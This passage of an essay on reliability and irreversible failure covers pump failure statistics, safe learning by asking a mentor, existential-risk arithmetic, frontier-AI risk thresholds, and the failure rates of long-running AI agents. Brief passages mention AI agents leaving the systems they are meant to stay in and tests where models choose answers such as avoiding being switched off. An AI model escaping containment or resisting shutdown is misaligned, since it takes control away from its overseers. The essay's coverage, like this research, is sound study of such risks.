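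$$\text{MTBF} = \text{MTTF} + \text{MTTR}.$$

Many data sheets leave out the repair time, which makes little difference if repairs are quick. Availability is the share of time that the system works:

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{MTTF}}{\text{MTTF} + \text{MTTR}}.$$

The steady pump has an MTTF of 1,000 hours. If it takes 10 hours to repair, its MTBF is 1,010 hours, its availability is 99%, and it fails about nine times a year. A pump that fails once an hour on average and restarts after 36 seconds has the same availability but fails about 8,700 times a year. Either could fill a farmer's tank, but a surgeon could not use the second in a heart-lung machine.

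Over many cycles of running and repair, the number of failures divided by the elapsed time approaches 1/MTBF. Someone who watches one machine for long enough can therefore estimate how often it fails.

An irreversible failure is a failure after which nobody can restore operation. It happens at most once, so the number of failures divided by the elapsed time goes to zero for both a very safe machine and a very dangerous one. The failure rate still gives the chance of failing in the next hour, and the MTTF is still an average over many copies. But for an owner who has only one copy and needs it for a time $t$, the relevant quantity is the survival probability $S(t)$.

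An average over many runs can even be an outcome that never happens. Suppose that an investor puts all her money into a venture every year, with a 90% chance of tripling it and a 10% chance of losing everything. After 20 years, the average result is $2.7^{20}$, or about 420 million, times the original stake. But about 88% of such investors have nothing, and the other 12% have about 3.5 billion times their stake. If she always chose the option with the highest average, she would continue every year until she was ruined.

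### Two factories with the same expected loss

Suppose two factories are each worth $10 million and earn $1 million a year before losses. In the leaky factory, pumps fail ten times a year, and each repair costs $10,000. The explosive factory has no small failures, but each year it has a 1% chance of an explosion that destroys it for good. Both lose an expected $100,000 per year of operation.

| Over 30 years | Leaky factory | Explosive factory |
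|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is still running at the end | 100% | 74% |
| Loss from failures | $2.7 to $3.3 million, in 95% of cases | nothing, or the whole $10 million |
| Average earnings minus losses | $27.0 million | $23.2 million |

The explosive factory does worse on average because an explosion also ends its later earnings, which the $10 million price leaves out. An accountant could add those lost earnings to the price, and the longer the factory would otherwise have run, the larger the addition.

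An insurer covering a thousand factories of either kind, all far apart, would pay about $100 million a year. On average, about ten explosive factories would blow up each year, and the number would usually be between 4 and 17, so the insurer could charge owners of both kinds nearly the same premium. Insurance turns a rare total loss into a steady cost, but it requires many copies that fail independently and a payer who survives the failures.

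The owners also learn at different speeds. In ten years, the leaky factory has about 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 10% and to test improvements. The explosive factory has a 90% chance of no explosions in that time, and a clean record would look the same if the true risk were a hundred times lower. A survey of explosive factories still in operation would find no past explosions, whatever the risk.

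### Learning when mistakes are permanent

Theorists usually judge a learning program by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than the best policy would have. The standard goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. Programs usually reach this goal by trying every action often enough to find the best one. If each mistake reduces the reward by at most one point, 1,000 mistakes in the first million steps reduce it by at most 1,000 points.

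A single bad step can destroy a machine, and then nothing it does later can make up for the loss. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a choice called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the program can't tell which is which. A program that guesses at random will choose wrongly half the time and lose nearly all the reward it could have had. Its average regret over $T$ steps is therefore about $T/2$ whichever action is the good one, and no other method does better in both cases.

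Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment resets from time to time, or that the program can get from any state to any other. Some theorists instead compare the program's performance with the best it could do from its present state. By this standard, a program trapped where every action is equally bad performs perfectly.

Even the weak standard of asymptotic optimality is dangerous to meet. An agent is a program that chooses actions and receives rewards. It is asymptotically optimal if its performance approaches the best achievable from wherever it is, in every environment that a computer could simulate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent will, with probability one, be either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent no longer gets recognizable opportunities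 to destroy itself, which for a capable agent in the real world would be a great loss of ability.

The proof begins with an agent that has tried some course of action a few times and never tries it again. One possible environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximum reward forever after the next try. An agent that has to do well in every environment must therefore keep trying every course of action, infinitely often. If one of them has at least a fixed positive chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually, just as the compass gait walker is certain to fall on Gaussian ground, although the agent's danger comes from its own exploration.

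The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. It also gives no timescale, so destruction could take a very long time. Engineers rarely need a guarantee that a machine will do well in every conceivable environment. The theorem is therefore an argument against demanding that guarantee, but it is much weaker evidence that learning machines in general will destroy themselves.

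An agent that weighs probabilities can decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent can take half a point per step or pull a lever that may start giving a full point at some unknown step. It initially assigns a 50% chance that the lever will never give a point. One pull at the start raises the agent's expected score, averaged over time with a discount factor of 0.9, from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a pull at step 100 still gives nothing, the chance that the lever will ever give a point drops to 1 in 103, and another pull would lower the expected score to at most 0.46. The agent then takes the half point forever. It may miss a better reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, but in a dangerous environment the same reasoning would let it decline a risky experiment.

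### Asking for help

If an agent cannot safely try everything, it needs another source of information. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more often it lets the mentor act. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it handing control to the mentor approaches zero.

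Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid where about one cell in five held a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and scored higher on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee explores safely, but the researchers warn that it could still destroy itself when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

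Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use survival probability as the objective. At each step the agent either acts or asks the mentor, and its score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at every step. The agent never observes these chances, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's. Because this is a total over the whole mission and not an average, it has to go to zero as the mission gets longer.

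The first result is that if the agent asks the mentor on a shrinking fraction of steps, then in some situations the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't reveal the right action in the next.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times, so it has to guess in at least 90% of sections. Under the paper's formula with a sensitivity of 1, each wrong guess adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and half that on average. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of survival is roughly 1 in 80,000.

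The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn, and an action that the mentor recommends in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations. The agent follows the policy it has learned so far but asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has asked about. Its regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help then go to zero as the mission gets longer.

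Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that also have to earn reward, in an environment that never resets. They prove that an agent guaranteed to avoid catastrophe, however catastrophe is defined, will also earn nearly as much as its mentor. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an unlimited number of possible states.

The guarantee takes effect very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on that share falls to 1% after $10^8$ steps for $n = 1$ and $10^{44}$ steps for $n = 10$. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues say that the method is not ready for practical use. The method can also be only as safe as the mentor allows, since the guarantee compares the agent with the mentor.

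Without a mentor, the agent can refuse to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models an agent that either does nothing, for a reward of zero, or follows a fixed policy that can gain at most one point and lose any amount. The policy works in familiar situations, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. The paper proves that an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no method achieves the standard goal.

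Between these extremes, their cautious agent acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situations, and stops where evidence shows that acting is harmful. If the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret per step goes to zero. The trusted region grows with the planned number of steps, so the agent accepts larger possible losses on longer missions. The model assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is false for an airplane in flight.

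### A constant risk to humanity

Human extinction is the extreme case of an irreversible failure. There is only one copy of the system, nobody can insure it, and nobody would be left to learn from the failure. If the chance of extinction is the same $r$ every year, the expected future is about $1/r$ years, and the chance of surviving $t$ years is $(1-r)^t$:

| Annual risk | Expected future | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
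|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% |

As with the pumps, humanity's mean survival time is longer than its median. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% every year, the mean is 1,000 years, but humanity has only an even chance of surviving for 693.

Humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years, so the rule of three puts the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes below about 0.001% a year. But if humans had gone extinct, nobody would be here to report it, so this evidence has the same weakness as the survey of explosive factories. It is also almost no help in estimating the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or advanced AI, which are new.

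### What a temporary reduction in risk is worth

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The term covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Whether lowering this risk is extremely valuable depends on what happens afterwards, as the two pumps show. Removing all risk from the steady pump for one hour adds one hour to its expected life. Reducing the defect-prone pump's risk of failing in its first hour from 5% to 4% adds more than ten hours, because a pump that survives the first hour runs for about another 1,000.

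Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, builds on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski that treats humanity like the steady pump. Every century of human existence has the same value $v$ and the same risk $r$, now measured per century. The expected value $V$ of the world is the chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the value of this century and everything after it:

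$$V = (1-r)(v+V), \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{v(1-r)}{r} \quad \text{and} \quad v + V = \frac{v}{r}.$$

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ raises the chance of survival by $fr$. The gain is therefore

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk makes the cut larger, but it also shortens the future that the cut protects, and the two effects cancel out. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth five years at a risk of 20% and 50 years at a risk of 2%.

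In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad concludes that people who think extinction risk is high should be less confident that reducing it has "astronomical" value. In one version of his model, the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half as much as this century if the risk is 20% per century, and 500 times as much if it is 0.02%. In another version, permanently cutting every century's risk by a tenth is worth only five-ninths as much as this century if the risk starts at 20%.

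The conclusion changes if the risk is high now but will soon fall for good, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Ord holds a view of this kind. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, in centuries of human existence. The columns differ in the risk per century after the dangerous period ends:

| Length of the dangerous period, including this century | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.01% |
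|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.36 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.13 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a constant risk of 20%, the same cut is worth 0.1. So the value is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper describes the hypothesis as less than 50 centuries of elevated risk followed by a risk of less than 1% per century, with each century more valuable than the previous one. The table leaves out that growth in value, and by its arithmetic a world that only just meets those limits gains almost nothing over one with constant risk.

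Thorstad examines three arguments that the risk will fall this far and finds none convincing. He quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilizations that survive by limiting the use of dangerous technology. For the table's right-hand column, those limits would have to hold for thousands of centuries. Settling other planets might also help, as a second pump does, but only against causes that cannot reach every settlement.

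According to a summary of his later paper *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, small reductions in the total risk over a very long time require enormous reductions in the risk per century. For example, someone who claims to lower the risk of extinction over the next billion years by one percentage point must assume at least a 1% chance of surviving that long. If the risk is constant, it must be less than about 1 in 2 million per century.

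The best reply to Thorstad appeals to uncertainty. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20% and a 10% chance to the best case in the table. The expected value of the cut is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 160, or about 16 centuries, nearly all of it from the less likely possibility. Someone who rejects the time of perils therefore needs to be almost certain that it is false. The reply is much weaker if the 10% chance is instead one in a million, because the decision then depends on a tiny probability of an enormous gain.

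A reader's comment on the forum version of Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* accepts that a constant later risk weakens the case for focusing on the distant future, but still finds the case strong. There is also a good case that ignores the distant future, since cutting the chance of extinction this century from 20% to 18% would save, on average, about 160 million of the people now alive. Thorstad's argument concerns only whether reducing the risk outweighs everything else, and he doesn't deny that it may be valuable.

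### Numerical limits for catastrophic AI risk

If a catastrophe caused by AI would be irreversible, the limit on its probability has to exist before the first one happens. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares possible forms of this limit. A risk threshold states how likely a harm of a given severity may be. A capability threshold states what a model may be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. A compute threshold is based on the computation used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger.

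Koessler and colleagues cite the UK rule that a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

The UK figures cannot be applied directly to a catastrophe that kills everyone. A reactor at the upper limit puts the people who live near it at risk, while an AI system with a 10⁻⁴ annual chance of causing extinction would put all eight billion people at risk, with about 800,000 expected deaths a year. Ord's one-in-six estimate, which covers all causes and not just AI, works out to about 0.2% a year, or 20 times the UK limit.

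Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. As an invented example, suppose that a model may add at most 1 in 100,000 per year to the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Ten groups try each year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. A model that doubles each group's chance reaches the limit, so the capability threshold is a doubling. A model that multiplies the chance by ten would need safeguards that deny help to at least eight groups out of nine. If there are 100 groups instead of ten, a model that doubles each group's chance adds ten times the allowed risk.

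### What the EU and the developers require

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues report that the companies may define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors.

The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models that could pose systemic risks, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes as those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to a talk titled *The EU Code of Practice*, developers have to manage four kinds of risk: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

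Under the Code, a developer must define risk tiers in advance, compare each model with them, and release it only if all its systemic risks are acceptable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, but each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The rule prevents a company from loosening its limit just before a release, but the company can still choose a loose limit at the start, so two companies can follow the Code with very different levels of risk.

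The developers' frameworks also rely mainly on capability levels. OpenAI uses levels such as "High" and "Critical", and announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. It released the model but restricted access to its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic judged in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both companies are judging what a model can do, not how often harm would follow.

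AI companies can also change their own safety frameworks. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. An aircraft maker cannot relax the FAA's limits on its own.

### Whether anyone can defend a number

Aviation also uses terms such as "extremely improbable", but the FAA's guidance ties each of them to a number. Without a number, "low" can mean one in a thousand to one person and one in a million to another. Numbers also make it possible to combine risks. If five companies each release four models a year, and each release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century, even though each company could honestly call its own risk low.

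Koessler and colleagues add that setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable. A threshold could also help companies spend safety money consistently and leave them free to replace a safeguard that no longer works well.

The objection is that nobody can estimate the probability well enough to compare it with a limit. Engineers can multiply the measured failure rates of an airplane's parts, but an AI catastrophe has no such list of parts, and one weakness could defeat several safeguards together. Unlike mechanical faults, human attackers look for the weakest safeguard and adapt when it changes. Four years of use without a catastrophe would show only that the rate is below about 0.75 per year, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁴ per year would take 30,000 years without one.

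A numerical limit could also encourage companies to underestimate risk. If a company may release a model only when its estimated risk is below 10⁻⁴, its analysts have an incentive to produce a figure like 10⁻⁵, which NASA's managers gave for losing a Shuttle. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive as an argument against risk thresholds, along with the difficulty of weighing harms against the benefits of a technology with many uses. They conclude that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

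That seems right for the estimates, but the difficulty of estimating is a weaker argument against publishing the limit. A company that says it would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year gives the public a limit to dispute, even if nobody can yet check whether a model meets it. An imprecise estimate can also be useful. If every credible estimate is above the limit, the decision does not depend on the exact number. If the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, as they probably will for powerful models, the company has not shown that the model is safe enough.

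Developers can count smaller, repairable failures, such as an AI agent leaving the computer system it is supposed to stay in, and use the counts to help estimate how often the first step toward a catastrophe happens. Estimating how often the remaining steps would follow requires a model of events that have never happened, and a small error in such a model can change the result by orders of magnitude, as it did for the lane-keeping vehicle.

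## Failure rates of long-running AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as writing code, running it and reading the result. One wrong action can spoil everything after it, so engineers can treat an agent like a machine that runs until it fails. Most agent failures are wrong or unfinished work that someone can redo, but a few are harmful actions, and there is far less data on those.

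### The half-life of an agent

Most of the data on unfinished work come from METR, a research organization that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, has agents try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agents' chance of success at each task length, measured as the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

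Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant failure rate $\lambda$ per minute of human time. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then $e^{-\lambda t}$, and its 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

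Ord's reasoning is that a long task consists of many small ones, that failing any of them fails the whole, and that current agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. His model has only one parameter, so a single horizon determines all the others:

$$T_p = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\;T_{50}.$$

The 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it.

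### Testing the constant rate

When Ord wrote, METR's best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. A constant rate predicts 19 minutes for the second, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Later models fit worse. METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 appear in a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025):

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate | 80% horizon METR measured |
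|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The gap in the last row is probably too large to be explained by noise in the 50% horizon alone. In March 2026, after publishing the figures for Opus 4.5, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Even if the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 were 20% shorter, a constant failure rate would still predict an 80% horizon of 74 minutes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had already reported 80% horizons that were a sixth to a quarter of 50% horizons, while a constant rate predicts about a third.

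Nobody can repeat the test properly on the newest models. METR labels measurements above 16 hours with its current tasks as unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, is in that range. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

OpenAI's records of its own research work can also be used to test whether agents fail at a constant rate. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Tasks in the second group are about twice as long, so a constant failure rate predicts that agents would complete $0.46^2$, or 21%, of them. In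 March, the agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, and a constant rate would have predicted 5% for the longer tasks.

On METR's short tasks, agents do worse than a constant failure rate predicts from the 50% horizon. At OpenAI, they do better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts from the shorter ones. In both cases, success falls more slowly with task length than Ord's constant-rate curve predicts. The OpenAI figures are harder to interpret because employees choose which tasks to give the agents and may assign long ones only when they expect success.

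OpenAI's work is also messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart is therefore a bad guide to real work. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

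A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce this pattern even if the failure rate never changes during any task. Suppose that 70% of tasks, whatever their length, are of a sort the agent handles well, with a half-life of 10 hours. On the other 30% its half-life is 20 minutes. Its overall chance of success on a task of $t$ minutes is

$$S(t) = 0.7 \times 2^{-t/600} + 0.3 \times 2^{-t/20}.$$

This curve crosses 80% at 26 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 51 minutes, almost exactly the times METR found for Claude Opus 4.5. Fitting a single curve to all the tasks would make the agent's failure rate appear to fall from about 0.67 per hour on the shortest tasks to 0.07 on the longest. The failure rate of a batch of pumps falls for the same reason when the defective ones break first.

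In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are around its 50% horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% would end in six successes or six failures. The success rates of OpenAI's agents also vary by type of work. They succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring the training of models, 72% at answering technical questions, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

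Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall with time. The failure rate is constant if the curve's shape parameter $k$ is 1 and falls over time if $k$ is below 1. The estimated $k$ is about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people, so the failure rate falls for both as the task goes on.

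But a falling curve across many tasks does not imply a falling failure rate within each one, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mix of tasks with constant failure rates can reproduce METR's fitted curve exactly. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.09. Such a curve could never show that agents become more reliable as they work, however accurately METR measured it.

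Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If the failure rate $\lambda$ is constant, the agent succeeds on a task of length $t$ with probability $p = e^{-\lambda t}$. Two independent runs both succeed with probability $p^2 = e^{-\lambda \times 2t}$, which is also the probability that one run succeeds on an equally hard task twice as long. This also holds for any mix of tasks, provided that the share of hard tasks is the same at every length. Two runs of a one-hour task should therefore both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the failure rate falls during a task, the matching length is more than two hours, and if it rises, the matching length is less.

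Zhao analyzed METR's public records of more than 60,000 runs. For the strongest models, two successes on one-hour tasks were typically as likely as one success on a task of roughly 80 to 85 minutes. This matching length was not clearly above two hours for any model in the main analyses, so the repeated runs are not evidence that the failure rate falls.

It is harder to tell whether the failure rate rises. For the five strongest models in METR's older set of tasks, the matching length was clearly below two hours, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. In the newer set, the result disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. Runs that fail together for some outside reason, such as a fault in the test system, would also produce a short matching length. METR also never gives an agent the same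 task at two lengths, so even a solid result could mean either that mistakes accumulate during a task or that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, but anyone can check the central step, which is given above.

For someone relying on an agent, the mix of chance and consistent failures may matter more than whether the failure rate rises or falls. Running a task again helps if the agent failed by chance, but not on the third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed. Six successes in six tries at a task are encouraging but still consistent with a failure chance of up to 39%.

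The choice of curve also has a large effect on estimates of the horizon at high reliability. If a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, its 99% horizon is about 4 minutes with a constant failure rate, but 15 seconds with a Weibull curve and $k = 0.6$. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the Weibull does, or about 5 minutes in this case. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR does not report them because doing so would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

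### Voting at every step

An agent that fails on 1% of its steps lasts 100 steps on average. Correcting each error before the next step builds on it can make the agent last longer.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied a language model to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, along with the current position, the previous move and the overall strategy. For every move they collected answers until one was ahead of every other by $k$ votes.

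The error rate falls exponentially in $k$. Suppose that each vote is right with probability $p$ and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, and its probability is $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$ times that of the original. Every way of winning has such a mirror image, so

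$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If each vote is 99% accurate and errors are independent:

| Lead required | Votes per step | Mean steps to an error | Chance of a clean run of 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote takes about one more call to the model and makes the system last 99 times as long. A wider margin helped the lane-keeping vehicle in a similar way. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical.

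Meyerson and colleagues used $k=3$ and a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, which made an error roughly once in 1,000 answers. At that error rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a clean run. Their run was clean, but it was only one run, and the formula assumes that errors are independent.

The evidence for independence is mixed. Before the main run, the model answered the same 10,000 steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. That test is weak because, at one error in 1,000, each pass would contain about ten errors, and if a tenth of them repeated, the test would still show no repeats 37% of the time. In the main run, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than they would be if errors were independent, as long as the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers removed many of the shared errors, but one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

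Voting makes things worse on any step where the model prefers a wrong answer. Suppose the model is right only 40% of the time on one of the million steps. Voting until one answer leads by three votes then picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four lowers that to 16%. In the last row of the table, this one step would lower the chance of a clean run from 99% to 16%. More votes from the same model don't help because they share the same error, so Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes or using different models.

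The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. Each move has one right answer, so votes can match exactly, and the models are given the strategy. In most work, an agent also has to choose the strategy, and it can carry out a bad plan without making an error in any step. Voting also has to happen before an action takes effect, which is easy for a move in a puzzle but may be slow or expensive for an agent operating other software.

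### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. If the test produces no harmful answers, the rule of three gives only an upper bound of about 0.3% on their rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same test by measuring how close each request came to producing a harmful answer.

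A language model generates text partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal a thousand times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer for every request in the test. Most of the risk comes from the few worst requests, so they look at how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. If $p_n$ is the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds, they find that $-\ln p_n$ often shrinks by about the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. They fit this trend to the ten worst requests in the test and extend it to larger $n$.

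As an invented example, suppose the worst request in a hundred has a 6 in a million probability of causing a failure, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of 1.2 in 10,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −12 and −9, so each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm by 0.75. For the worst request in 10,000, the logarithm should be about −6.75, a probability of 0.1%. For the worst in 100,000, it should be about −5.1, or 0.6%, which is about a thousand times the probability for the worst in a hundred.

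Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of up to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests. When they forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole set, they were typically off by a factor of about 20. Those forecasts are too rough to certify a failure rate, but they may be good enough to warn a developer that a test with no harmful answers is weak evidence of safety.

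In another experiment, a model received 100,000 different sets of instructions and answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to avoid being switched off. The forecasts were again more accurate than the simpler method's. However, choosing an answer on a questionnaire is very different from acting with real tools, as an agent does.

The method assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt. It also assumes that the worst cases follow the same trend as less severe ones, as does extrapolating from near misses to car crashes.

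Estimating the probability that a request gets a harmful answer takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number through importance sampling, steering the model toward harmful answers and then correcting the estimate for the steering.

### Scores for reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tries to score agents on reliability separately from ability, with scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The consistency score comes from running each task several times, taking the share of successes $\hat p$, and averaging $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every task therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. Robustness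 includes how much of its success rate an agent keeps when something in its environment breaks, and predictability includes whether its stated confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right.

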